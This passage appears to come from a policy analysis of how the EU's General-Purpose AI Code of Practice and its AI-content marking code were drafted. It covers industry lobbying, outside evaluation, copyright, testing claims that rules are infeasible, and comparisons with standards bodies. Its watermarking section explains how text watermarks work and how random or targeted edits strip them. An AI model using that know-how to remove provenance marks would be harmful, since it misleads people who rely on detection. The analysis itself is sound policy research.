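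It is less clear who obtained the last deletion. Microsoft's April paper doesn't mention the robots.txt question, which suggests the company could have accepted it. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed the final code's treatment of third-party datasets, so at least part of the industry still cared about the issue. The Chairs may also have decided that such a small check was not worth keeping.

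### Outside evaluation

The first draft committed providers to "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the AI Act did not yet provide for such external audits. The Act's preamble mentions internal or external testing, as appropriate.

In the second draft, the Chairs wrote that some respondents wanted stricter requirements for outside assessment, while others wanted the commitment to be "entirely voluntary". Providers in particular worried that there were few qualified assessors, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might turn into a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants continued to press for mandatory testing.

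The Chairs responded by setting conditions on when outside assessors were needed. A provider would need them for a given risk unless it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. Providers that did use outside assessors could disagree with their recommendations, as long as they reported the disagreement. These were real concessions to the providers, and the Chairs said they were responding to concerns.

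In the third draft, the Chairs moved the other way. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft was considerably diluted overall but would make it harder for providers to opt out of external assessment.

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Microsoft objected that the code should encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only when the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. If a large company with an excellent testing team built a model with new and dangerous capabilities, those capabilities alone would have brought in outside assessors under the second draft, whereas Microsoft's wording would not even have encouraged the company to use them.

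interface, a European technology policy think tank, asked for the reverse. It wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only for a provider that had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor.

The final text is closer to interface's position. Outside evaluation is the default, with two exceptions. A provider doesn't need it if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks are already well understood, or if the provider searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The Chairs' example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. This matches the four weeks interface had proposed, but four weeks is a common deadline, so the match could be a coincidence. The first exception goes beyond anything interface had suggested and will matter for models that differ little from their predecessors.

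Microsoft had argued that the Act left the choice between internal and external testing to providers. The Chairs evidently read the Act differently, or thought that a voluntary code could ask for more. They had some freedom in how strictly they read the Act, and they used it to favour external testing. This weakens the legal explanation for the change on discrimination.

### What Microsoft won and lost

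Microsoft wrote about both the second and third drafts, so we can compare its papers to check whether it got the changes it wanted. If it repeated a complaint in April, the changes made in March had not satisfied it.

| Microsoft's complaint in February 2025 | What happened by April |
|---|---|
| Checks on third-party datasets and the duty to ensure lawful access | The Chairs cut back the first and replaced the second with a promise not to bypass barriers such as paywalls |
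| Copyright preamble based on interpretations of the law | The Chairs shortened it |
| Fixed percentages of engineering hours for risk assessment | No longer in Microsoft's paper |
| Overly detailed security measures | No longer in Microsoft's paper |
| Reviews every six months | Microsoft now objected to a different review, tied to each model |
| Documentation that could reveal trade secrets | Repeated, though Microsoft saw improvement |
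| Resources and access for outside evaluators | Repeated |
| Duties that cover products built on models, not just the models | Repeated |
| Monitoring of models after release | Repeated |

Microsoft repeated four of the nine complaints and raised a fifth in another form. It had clearly made progress on the two copyright complaints. It did not mention the remaining two, perhaps because the Chairs had conceded them or because it had decided to concentrate on other things.

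The April paper also contained a new request, to move harmful manipulation to the optional risks. Microsoft argued, much as in the case against listing discrimination, that manipulation was not specific to a model's advanced capabilities, was hard to measure in the model alone, and was already covered by another part of the Act. This time the Chairs refused, even though Microsoft had private access to the drafters and a respectable legal argument. Harmful manipulation is one of the four fixed risks in the final code.

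This is one company's record, and the two papers may leave out requests it made elsewhere. Other providers sometimes wanted different things. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, praised the third draft in its comments (*EU AI Act*) for making model release decisions more transparent. Hugging Face was reportedly on the list for the provider workshops, so the Chairs would have heard more than one industry position even there.

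### What became stricter after the third draft

If private access in the last months had simply let providers rewrite the code, its copyright rules should have become weaker throughout. Several became stronger:

| Subject | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy websites | "make reasonable efforts to exclude" them from crawling | "exclude" those that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers |
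| Opt-outs expressed by means other than robots.txt | "make best efforts to identify and comply with" them | "identify and comply with" them |
| Copying in a model's output | Reasonable efforts against repeated infringement | Technical safeguards "to prevent" infringing copies of training content |
| Complaints from rightsholders | A way to submit them | A way to submit them, and a duty to act "within a reasonable time" |
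| Information about crawlers | Publication given as an example | Publication and automatic notice of updates |

The final preamble also states that copyright is "based on prior consent" unless an exception applies. The second draft had a similar statement, but the Chairs removed it from the third.

Providers gained some qualifications in return. Signatories must follow a new version of the robots.txt standard only if the body that maintains the standard has shown it to be "technically feasible and implementable", and other opt-out methods only if they are technically implementable. The Chairs also softened a measure that matters a great deal to Google. In the first draft, a provider with a search engine had to ensure that refusing AI crawlers did not make a website harder to find. In the second and third drafts, the Chairs only encouraged this, and in the final code the encouragement covers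 only direct effects on search indexing.

We can't say with confidence who got the wording tightened, because nobody outside the process saw the versions between March and July. Rightsholders had the most obvious interest in it. COMMUNIA is an association that campaigns for the public domain, and its *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) had called the third draft "a mixed bag" and regretted its lack of copyright transparency. But not every critic outside the industry wanted stricter rules. Bruegel is a Brussels economic think tank, and its *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) found the same draft "unnecessarily restrictive".

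Industry reactions to the final code were also mixed. Bitkom liked that the safety rules focus on results rather than prescribed methods, but objected to new legal uncertainty and to more paperwork for handling rightsholders' complaints. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, praised the protection of trade secrets and a closer fit with the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

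### Washington, Brussels and the drive to simplify

Political pressure, rather than lobby papers, could explain some changes. Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the code. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, reported that in the letter the Mission called the code too burdensome and argued for pausing the AI Act's implementation.

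This letter can't have caused the two most disputed changes in the third draft, because that draft had already appeared on 11 March. It could have affected the final text, but that text kept outside evaluation and strengthened several copyright rules, which would be surprising if the Commission had given in to the US government. The Commission also didn't pause the duties for model providers.

American pressure had started earlier. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned at the AI summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" the technology, and President Trump threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. Both happened while the Chairs were working on the third draft. They may have made the Commission more cautious, but there is no known link to any particular provision.

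The Commission's own plans to reduce regulation better explain the general direction of the third draft. At the same summit, Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the code a week earlier. The AI Office gave the Chairs legal advice and organisational support throughout, so they would have known what the Commission wanted even without instructions.

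The third draft was simpler. The Chairs dropped all the key performance indicators, which were specific checks and targets attached to the measures, such as keeping a list of the piracy websites a provider had excluded. They wrote that they had focused on streamlining and clarifying the text, which probably explains many cuts that nobody had to lobby for individually.

However, simplification doesn't explain which risks were made optional, since moving discrimination from one list to another didn't shorten the code. Not every change helped the small European companies that the Commission said it wanted to support, either. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, noted that many of the second draft's copyright concessions for smaller firms had disappeared from the third. Most had been exemptions from the performance indicators and were no longer needed. But the third draft also removed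 smaller firms' exemption from setting up a complaints system.

Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient". At the same time, campaigners were calling the draft diluted. Both sides had good reason to sound dissatisfied while they could still change the text, so their complaints are weak evidence of who had gained more or whether the Chairs had found a fair middle.

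The political climate seems to have favoured a shorter and lighter code, and providers' objections then helped determine where the Chairs cut. The two influences are hard to separate because the companies adapted their arguments to the politics. Meta, for example, wrote in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach" and threatened innovation in the EU, a concern close to one the Commission already had.

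### Who signed the GPAI code

Most large providers signed the whole code. As of September 2026, the European Commission's list of 21 full signatories also included IBM and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave and Pleias. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on it.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had made nearly the same complaint about the second draft, although the Chairs had changed a great deal since then. Either the changes did not address Meta's concerns, or it objected to having a code of this kind at all.

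xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. It therefore accepted the chapter with outside evaluation and rejected the one from which the Chairs had removed the dataset checks. That supports the view of insiders who had described copyright as the most sensitive subject for the industry.

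Google signed the code but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Microsoft signed although it had not got its way on outside evaluation and harmful manipulation, so neither point can have been a condition for its signature, however firmly it had argued them in April. The Chairs could not have known this for certain while drafting.

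### Objections and signatures in the marking code

Outsiders can more easily establish who objected first to the marking code, because the AI Office published the minutes of its November 2025 workshops. For example, if the Chairs later limited where labels must appear, outsiders could check that participants had already warned that people ignore labels when there are too many, and see who had attended the meeting. They would need a leak to do the same for the GPAI code's provider workshops.

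An early objection would still not prove influence. The AI Act has lighter labelling rules for artistic and satirical works, so the Chairs had a legal reason to allow for some differences whatever participants told them.

The marking code had roughly 190 signatures by the end of July 2026. This suggests that many companies found its demands acceptable, but it is weak evidence that the signatories had shaped them, because the legal duties were about to apply and a company could sign just one of the two sections.

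## How can drafters test a claim that a rule is not feasible?

A company that calls a rule infeasible may mean that nobody knows how to do what the rule requires. It may also mean that doing it would be expensive, premature or risky, or that the law doesn't require it. The drafters of the two EU codes heard all of these objections, and testing each one takes different evidence. Objections to marking AI-generated text are the easiest to check, because the duty took effect in August 2026 and we can now compare them with what companies do.

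### Five kinds of objection

Four of the examples below come from Microsoft's paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Smaller companies raised the one about cost in the last consultation round on the marking code, according to CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage*.

| Objection | Example | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Technically impossible | The tools for testing systemic risks in languages other than English don't work at scale | Independent attempts to run such tests, language by language |
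| Too costly | Large platforms can absorb complex marking and detection systems more easily than small firms can | Staff hours and bills, by size of company |
| Too early | A risk report due four weeks after notifying the AI Office of a model would often come before training ends | Development timetables, and what a provider knows at each stage |
| Harmful to security or trade secrets | Exact sizes of training datasets could reveal how a model was made | Who would see the numbers, and what a rival could do with them |
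| Outside the law's scope | The draft asked for reports on "near-misses", but the Act covers only confirmed serious incidents | The text of the Act |

Drafters can often learn more from the amendment a company proposes than from its complaint. Microsoft asked the Chairs to limit multilingual testing to languages that a provider claims to support, not to drop it, so its objection was to testing in other languages. It also proposed reporting dataset sizes as ranges, so that a provider that had used 4.7 trillion data points could report between 1 and 10 trillion without revealing the exact number.

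The strength of a trade secret objection depends heavily on who would receive the information. Providers keep their full technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, so the main risk with that documentation is a leak from a regulator. Information for downstream providers is more sensitive, because some of them compete with the company that supplies it. The Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* proposed a different level of disclosure for each audience, with much less for the general public than for companies building on a model. Drafters could answer many trade secret objections this way without deleting any disclosure requirements.

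Some objections combine practical and legal reasons. Microsoft opposed compulsory outside assessment partly because evaluation science was immature and qualified assessors were scarce, and partly because the Act did not require it. Drafters could check the first two reasons by counting assessors and looking at their work, and both could disappear within a few years. The legal reason would remain even if assessors became plentiful.

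### Why these claims are hard to judge

Providers usually hold the evidence on whether a rule is feasible. In August 2024, while the AI Office was recruiting participants for the GPAI code, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year. The company was divided over whether to release them, which seemed responsible but could hurt the business, since some users said they would use ChatGPT less.

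A regulator who looked only at released products that summer would have concluded that OpenAI could not watermark its text. At least part of the obstacle was commercial, and a general rule could reduce that part, because users have less reason to leave a provider that marks its text if its competitors have to do the same.

Providers also gain from overstating the difficulty, and they rarely pay anything if the claim later turns out to be wrong.

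Drafters can't correct for this just by believing the other side. Campaigners don't face the consequences if a rule proves unworkable. Developers of marking techniques, who took part in drafting the marking code, can profit from a rule that requires their products. A large provider may also accept an expensive rule because its smaller competitors would struggle to comply.

### Do companies overstate the difficulty?

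Nemitz and Oueslati think companies follow a strategy of "complain, then comply". In their main example, Google first claimed it could not handle requests to remove search results under the right to be forgotten, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They also mention car manufacturers, who have often protested that new emission limits went too far and then met them soon after.

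They give no source for either example. The number of removals shows that Google built a system that works at scale, but not what it cost or how well it handles difficult requests. We also can't use two well-known cases to estimate how often companies exaggerate.

Studies that compare predicted and actual costs are more systematic. The best known, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000) by the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, covers 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for three.

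The details support Nemitz and Oueslati less strongly than this suggests. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rule had achieved less than planned, for instance when some companies didn't comply. For most types of rule, forecasters overestimated the cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, about as often as they underestimated it. They consistently overestimated it only for rules that used economic incentives, where companies found cheaper methods that nobody had predicted. A 2005 review of 47 rules by the White House's Office of Management and Budget found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more so.

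Regulators, not companies, made most of these forecasts, so we can't use them to judge how much to discount an objection from Google or Microsoft. Such studies also cover only rules that regulators adopted. If an agency dropped a rule because it was unworkable, there is no actual cost to compare with the forecast, so the sample makes objections look weaker than they were.

The other side usually cites how few codes of conduct have been approved under the GDPR. But companies had little interest in such codes even before the GDPR. The CCIA study cites a 2010 Commission report that found companies rarely used codes under the previous data protection law and did not consider them satisfactory. The description of the approval process as "tortuous" also comes from a study of that earlier law.

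This is good evidence that a code can fail because it is too much trouble to get approved, but weak evidence that the rules in such codes were unworkable, because companies had to follow the GDPR with or without a code and most did so without one. The AI codes avoided part of the approval problem because the Commission organised the drafting itself and assessed each finished code within about a month.

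### Marking AI-generated text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the marking of generated content to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The legislators therefore expected feasibility objections and left others to decide how much weight to give them.

Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* reports that industry participants again raised concerns about technical feasibility in the last round of workshops on the marking code. The objection is most serious for text, because a paragraph has perhaps a hundred words, which anyone can change, while an image has millions of pixels in which a provider can hide a mark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, still calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

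#### How a text watermark works

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the usual method of watermarking text. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good candidates, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about the weather. The model normally picks between them using a random number, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the sequence of choices fits it.

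The method works only where the model has several good continuations to choose from. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one, so the model cannot add the mark there. Computer code and factual passages therefore carry a weaker signal than an essay, and a short passage carries a weaker signal than a long one.

OpenAI has tested its own version, called textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports these results for a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked passages by mistake:

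- The detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes.)
- At 400 tokens, it found about 95%.
- For mathematics, the rates were "substantially lower".
- After a change to a quarter of the words, detection fell to 17%.

Moderate editing can remove most of the signal when the changes are spread through the text. For a rough calculation, suppose the key uses the four preceding words. The detector can then check a word properly only if that word and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor changes a quarter of the words at random, the chance of this is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so about three quarters of the signal is lost. Rewriting one paragraph in four would do much less damage, because the other three would stay intact. OpenAI's system may differ in detail.

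False alarms make up a larger share of flags as detection gets worse. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which 100 carry the mark. The detector would find 80 of these and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900. If editing reduced detection to 17%, the detector would find 17 and still wrongly flag 9, so about one flag in three would be false.

Targeted editing removes a watermark more effectively than random editing. The United Nations University describes a 2025 technique that identifies the words most likely to carry the signal and rewrites only those, which removes most of the watermark but keeps the meaning. Developers began releasing open-source tools against the new watermarks within hours, according to InfoQ (2026).

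#### What the Commission's own study found

The Commission also asked an independent expert, Giovanni Puccetti of an Italian research institute, to review the technology. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) compared five approaches: watermarks, marks built into the model itself, metadata, logs of what a model has written, and detectors that look for typical AI phrasing. Puccetti found that for each legal requirement, at least one approach came close to meeting it, but no approach met them all.

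The main difficulty is a trade-off between making a mark hard to remove and making it hard to misuse. If a watermark survives editing, somebody can insert a false accusation into a marked text and the mark will still attribute the whole text to the provider. Digitally signed metadata can't be forged in this way, but it is easy to remove and works only in richer file formats, not in text pasted into an email. Using both helps, although an attacker can still strip the metadata and then alter the text.

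Puccetti supported only some of the objections. He found that marking text costs little compared with generating it and does not significantly lower its quality. He also concluded that no approach would work across providers unless they and the authorities agreed on it. A company is therefore right to say that it can't achieve interoperability alone, but this is a reason to have a common rule.

#### How the drafters wrote the rule

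The final code requires a watermark in free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. The first draft had also required fingerprinting (storing a compact signature of each output for later comparison) or internal logging "where necessary", but the final version makes both optional.

The Chairs also treated detection more cautiously than marking. Providers must generally give users a free tool to check content, but another law firm, PLMJ, notes that the code deals separately with access to less reliable tools, such as watermark detection in free-form text. Some measures include a feasibility clause. For instance, signatories must preserve existing metadata marks only "to the extent technically feasible and recognisable as per open standards", as quoted by the news industry's standards body, IPTC.

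This was a reasonable response to an objection that was partly right. The Chairs kept the duty to mark text but removed it where the signal is weakest. However, many fake reviews and social media posts are shorter than 150 words, so the exemption leaves them unmarked. Detection is also still unreliable just above the threshold, where OpenAI's detector misses about one in five unedited passages.

#### What companies do in 2026

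Anthropic signed the marking code in July 2026 and announced its watermark on 14 August. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google has built into Gemini. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that SynthID-Text goes back to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
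| Where text carries a mark | Worldwide, in output from supported models | By default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU |
| Business customers using the model directly | Marked automatically | Can switch the mark on, in any country |
| Who can use the detector | Eligible organisations such as regulators, media and researchers, and companies checking their own output | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

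Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* reports that most of its current models support the watermark, including some it launched before the duty began. One older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not apply the watermark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. OpenAI announced its rollout in October, two months before the deadline for systems already on the market, and said the rollout would take several weeks.

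The two companies also show why drafters should compare providers' answers. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit marking by region. OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU. If a provider had told the Chairs that an EU rule would force it to mark text everywhere, OpenAI's rollout would have been useful evidence against that claim. However, OpenAI's regional limits may prove less durable than it hopes.

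Marking text turned out to be feasible at scale, but the mark can't be detected reliably after someone has edited the text, and neither company claims it can. Anthropic says that a complete rewrite will remove the mark, and that finding the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point.

### Ways to test an objection

The easiest test is for drafters to ask for data with each objection. A useful answer includes what the company measured, under what conditions, and what level it could meet. OpenAI's results are a good example because they include the length of the passages, the subject, the error rate and the amount of editing. But OpenAI published them four months after the marking code was finished, so other participants could not use them during the drafting.

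Companies can also choose their test conditions. One that wanted to make text watermarking look unworkable could report results only for short mathematical passages. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID, but Rijo notes that it gave no figures for the comparison. A shared benchmark would make such claims easier to check, and the Chairs discussed benchmarking in their last round of workshops. Small firms may have a valid objection but nobody to run the tests, so drafters could accept a rough estimate from them and ask the large providers for measurements.

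Independent technical studies avoid the conflict of interest. Puccetti finished his manuscript in January 2026, between the first and second drafts of the marking code, early enough to influence the text. He could separate the objections that the research supported from those it didn't. But outside experts depend largely on published work, so they can miss a system that a company has built and not released. OpenAI had kept such a system to itself in 2024, and in January 2026 neither it nor Anthropic had released a text watermark.

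A pilot can show what happens in real use. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers. By Anthropic's account, the difference was not statistically significant. That is better evidence on text quality than either side's opinion. But the company that ran the trial had an interest in the result, and user ratings don't measure how easily an attacker could remove the mark. An independent body could design such a trial for the company to run. The main obstacle is time, since the Chairs of the marking code had about seven months for all three drafts.

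Phased deadlines suit the objection that a rule comes too early. Providers had four extra months to add marking to existing systems, so Anthropic could start with its new models and then add it to older ones. The Center for Data Innovation wanted a similar approach for the whole GPAI code, in which the AI Office would begin with duties that companies could already meet, based on industry practice, and add to them in later versions.

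This would have kept impossible demands out of the code, but it treats what companies do now as the limit of what they can do. In 2024, for example, OpenAI had the means to watermark text but did not do so. A demanding rule with a later start date puts more pressure on companies than an easy rule with a promise to tighten it, though companies may spend the extra time lobbying for another delay.

Smaller duties for small firms address cost directly. Every signatory to the marking code is expected to document how it complies, with allowance for its size and resources. That allowance makes sense for paperwork but less sense for the marks themselves, because a deceptive article does the same harm whether it came from a start-up's model or from Google's. If small providers didn't have to mark text at all, people who wanted unmarked text could use their models.

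Drafters can also set a result and let companies choose the method. The CCIA study raises concerns about very detailed rules but acknowledges that a very general code gives companies no practical help. It recommends deciding the level of detail separately for each duty, because a technical requirement may need a different level from a measure to reduce risk. It also recommends involving providers closely in those decisions.

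The first part of this advice is sensible. For text marking, a result-based rule could require providers to detect 80% of unedited 200-token passages with no more than 1% false alarms. Providers could then switch to a better technique without waiting for a new code. But the drafters would have to choose the test passages, decide how much editing to allow for, and find somebody to run the test. A regulator can more easily check whether a provider uses a watermark at all, which is what the final code requires. A result-based rule might be impossible to enforce for a risk such as harmful manipulation, because even how to measure it is disputed. Involving providers closely also has a drawback here as well as benefits, because they would be helping to set the level that they then have to reach.

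A duty that is unworkable for one company is sometimes possible if several share it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, so its developer can't guarantee that the output stays marked. WITNESS, a campaign group that took part in drafting the marking code, accepted that such concerns were "real but addressable". It suggested that developers build marking into the model during training, that companies adapting the model preserve it where feasible, and that hosting platforms make sure the models they distribute have it. Output from many ordinary users would then stay marked, but a determined propagandist could still remove the marking and run the model privately. Small hosting platforms might also object to the cost.

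All of these tests would be more useful if drafters published their reasons for each change. In the second draft of the GPAI code, the Chairs explained how they had responded to worries about a shortage of outside assessors, so an assessor with spare capacity could have written in to disagree. Publishing reasons takes time, and the Chairs had little of it. They would also have to leave out confidential figures, and might write something too vague to dispute. But if the reason is specific, such as "watermarks are unreliable in text under 200 tokens", drafters can check it again when they revise the code and lower the threshold if detectors have improved.

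## How do other rule-making bodies balance companies and critics?

The Chairs of the GPAI code wrote the text themselves, took no votes and set no limit on how many participants of one kind could join. In most standards committees, the members write the text and then vote on it, and some committees limit how many seats one kind of member can hold. US agencies have also tried letting the affected parties bargain until everyone agrees.

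| Process | Who may take part | Who writes | Who votes | Cap on one group's share | Observers and other non-voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI code, 2024–2025 | About 1,000 eligible organisations and individuals | 13 independent Chairs | Nobody | None | Could comment like everyone else | Published July 2025; 22 companies have signed all or part |
| European AI standards committee (JTC 21), since 2021 | Experts sent by national standards bodies, plus accredited interest groups | Working groups of these experts | National standards bodies | None | Interest groups can comment and lead working groups | Late; no standard had legal effect by February 2026 |
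| Committees under ANSI rules (US) | Anyone directly and materially affected | The committee | Committee members | Usually one-third for safety standards, one-half for others | The public can comment and appeal | Thousands of voluntary standards |
| US negotiated rulemaking | The agency and representatives of affected interests, normally up to 25 people | The committee, with a facilitator | All must normally agree | None, but the agency must seek balance | The public can watch, and comment later | Disputed savings in time and lawsuits |
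| US facial recognition talks, 2014–2016 | Anyone | Participants | No formal vote | None | No separate status | Privacy groups left; voluntary guidelines followed |
| UK copyright and AI code, 2023–2024 | Invited AI developers and rightsholders | The invited group, convened by a government office | All had to agree | None | None | No code |
| EU Code of Practice on Disinformation, 2018 | Platforms, other technology firms and advertisers | The future signatories | The signatories agreed on the text | None | A panel of critics gave an opinion | Signed in 2018, rewritten in 2022 |
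| China's TC260 | Companies, state institutes and universities | Named organisations, including companies | Committee members | One-half, under general Chinese rules | The public can comment on drafts | Detailed standards that regulators use |

Of the eight, only the GPAI code gave the drafting to people who had to be free of any financial stake in the result.

### The European committee for AI standards

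CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which is writing harmonised standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. JTC 21 doesn't cover the model providers' duties in the GPAI code, but many of the same companies take part.

National bodies appoint experts to working groups, which draft by consensus. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, after which the national bodies vote. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has found the standard satisfactory and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

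#### How many of the experts come from companies?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaigners searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21:

| Affiliation | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
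| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the sample. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, usually one per firm. Nearly a quarter worked for US companies, which tended to send several people each. The sample included four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's agency for digital technologies, puts the committee at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, so the campaigners had identified less than half of it. If the total was 300 and all 78 company and consultancy people were members, the true share could lie anywhere between 26%, if none of the unidentified members came from business, and 78%, if all of them did. A consultant looking for clients may well have more reason than a civil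 servant to advertise their committee work, though the campaigners saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

In February 2026, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. Only two months before that launch, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still the majority.

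The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample had ticked "independent", the non-company share of the 143 would have been as high as 62%. A self-employed consultant could reasonably choose that label, and consultants in JTC 21 don't have to declare publicly who pays them. The questionnaire results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or how the task group sorted them.

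The Commission can't easily check either. It told the Ombudsman that the platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs that person.

#### National delegations

The share of experts affects the drafting, but the national bodies vote. Each forms its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. Few of these committees publish their membership lists, and those that do have many members from business. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the French AI committee's members came from industry and 4% from civil society. In the British committee, which still takes part despite Brexit, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members came from industry.

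A company with offices in several countries can join several of these national committees. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told the campaigners that a company like Google would settle matters in the national committees before they reached European level. An anonymous expert described seven people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to "all have the same line manager".

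Colleagues in a JTC 21 meeting appear only under their names and countries, so seven who agree can give the impression of agreement across Europe. In the GPAI plenary, seven allies would have been under 1% of the participants.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to the campaigners. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed rather than the employer's, but the post still gives its holder a good deal of influence over what the committee agrees. Far fewer members are active than the membership lists suggest. An officer in one national committee estimated that about 20 people kept track of the work and that "maximum five" wrote standards.

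#### A seat without a vote

Standards bodies often have several kinds of non-voting participants. In ISO, the main international standards organisation, a country can join a committee as an observing member. It then receives documents, attends meetings and comments, but doesn't have the voting duties of a full member. Outside organisations can obtain "liaison" status, which lets them comment and send experts to working groups but not vote.

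JTC 21 has two important groups of non-voters. One is the Commission, which had seven officials registered as observers in early 2026. They explain the Act to the experts and warn them when a draft is unlikely to pass the final check, but they don't write the text. Their advice is hard to ignore because the Commission decides whether to accept the finished standard.

The other group consists of four bodies that EU law recognises as representatives of interests that standards committees tend to neglect. They are often called Annex III organisations, after the part of the standardisation regulation that sets the criteria for them. The European Commission described their work in JTC 21 and gave their average annual EU funding for standards work of every kind, not just AI:

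| Organisation | Whom it represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

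Leading a working group can matter more than having a vote, because the convenor judges when the experts have reached consensus. But the organisation that holds the most important convenor post represents small businesses, which share some of the larger companies' interests in cheap compliance. The unions' representative, Natalia Giorgi, told Corporate Europe Observatory that consolidating feedback and attending meetings was "a full-time job". Another non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the documents.

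Anyone in a member country can also comment during the public enquiry without joining the national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. By then, however, the experts have a complete draft, and commenters cannot vote on it. Participants in the GPAI code could not vote either, but they could comment on three drafts.

#### What companies won and lost in JTC 21

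Companies can gain from an existing text, as an argument over quality management shows. According to an expert active in both committees, US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at the international level and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Critics objected that the standard covered how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act sets requirements for products. They also objected to the international definition of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own "opportunity and profit".

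The companies didn't get the standard adopted unchanged. The experts agreed to review it line by line and keep only what fitted the Act, and the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty. The dispute delayed that part of the work by more than a year. Some of the campaigners' sources suspected that large companies had wanted the delay, but these sources offered no proof, and the mismatch between the standard and the Act was serious enough to explain a long dispute.

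JTC 21's standards have taken longer than the GPAI code. The Commission first asked for them in May 2023, and in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that none had appeared in the Official Journal. The GPAI code took about nine months from the opening plenary to the final text.

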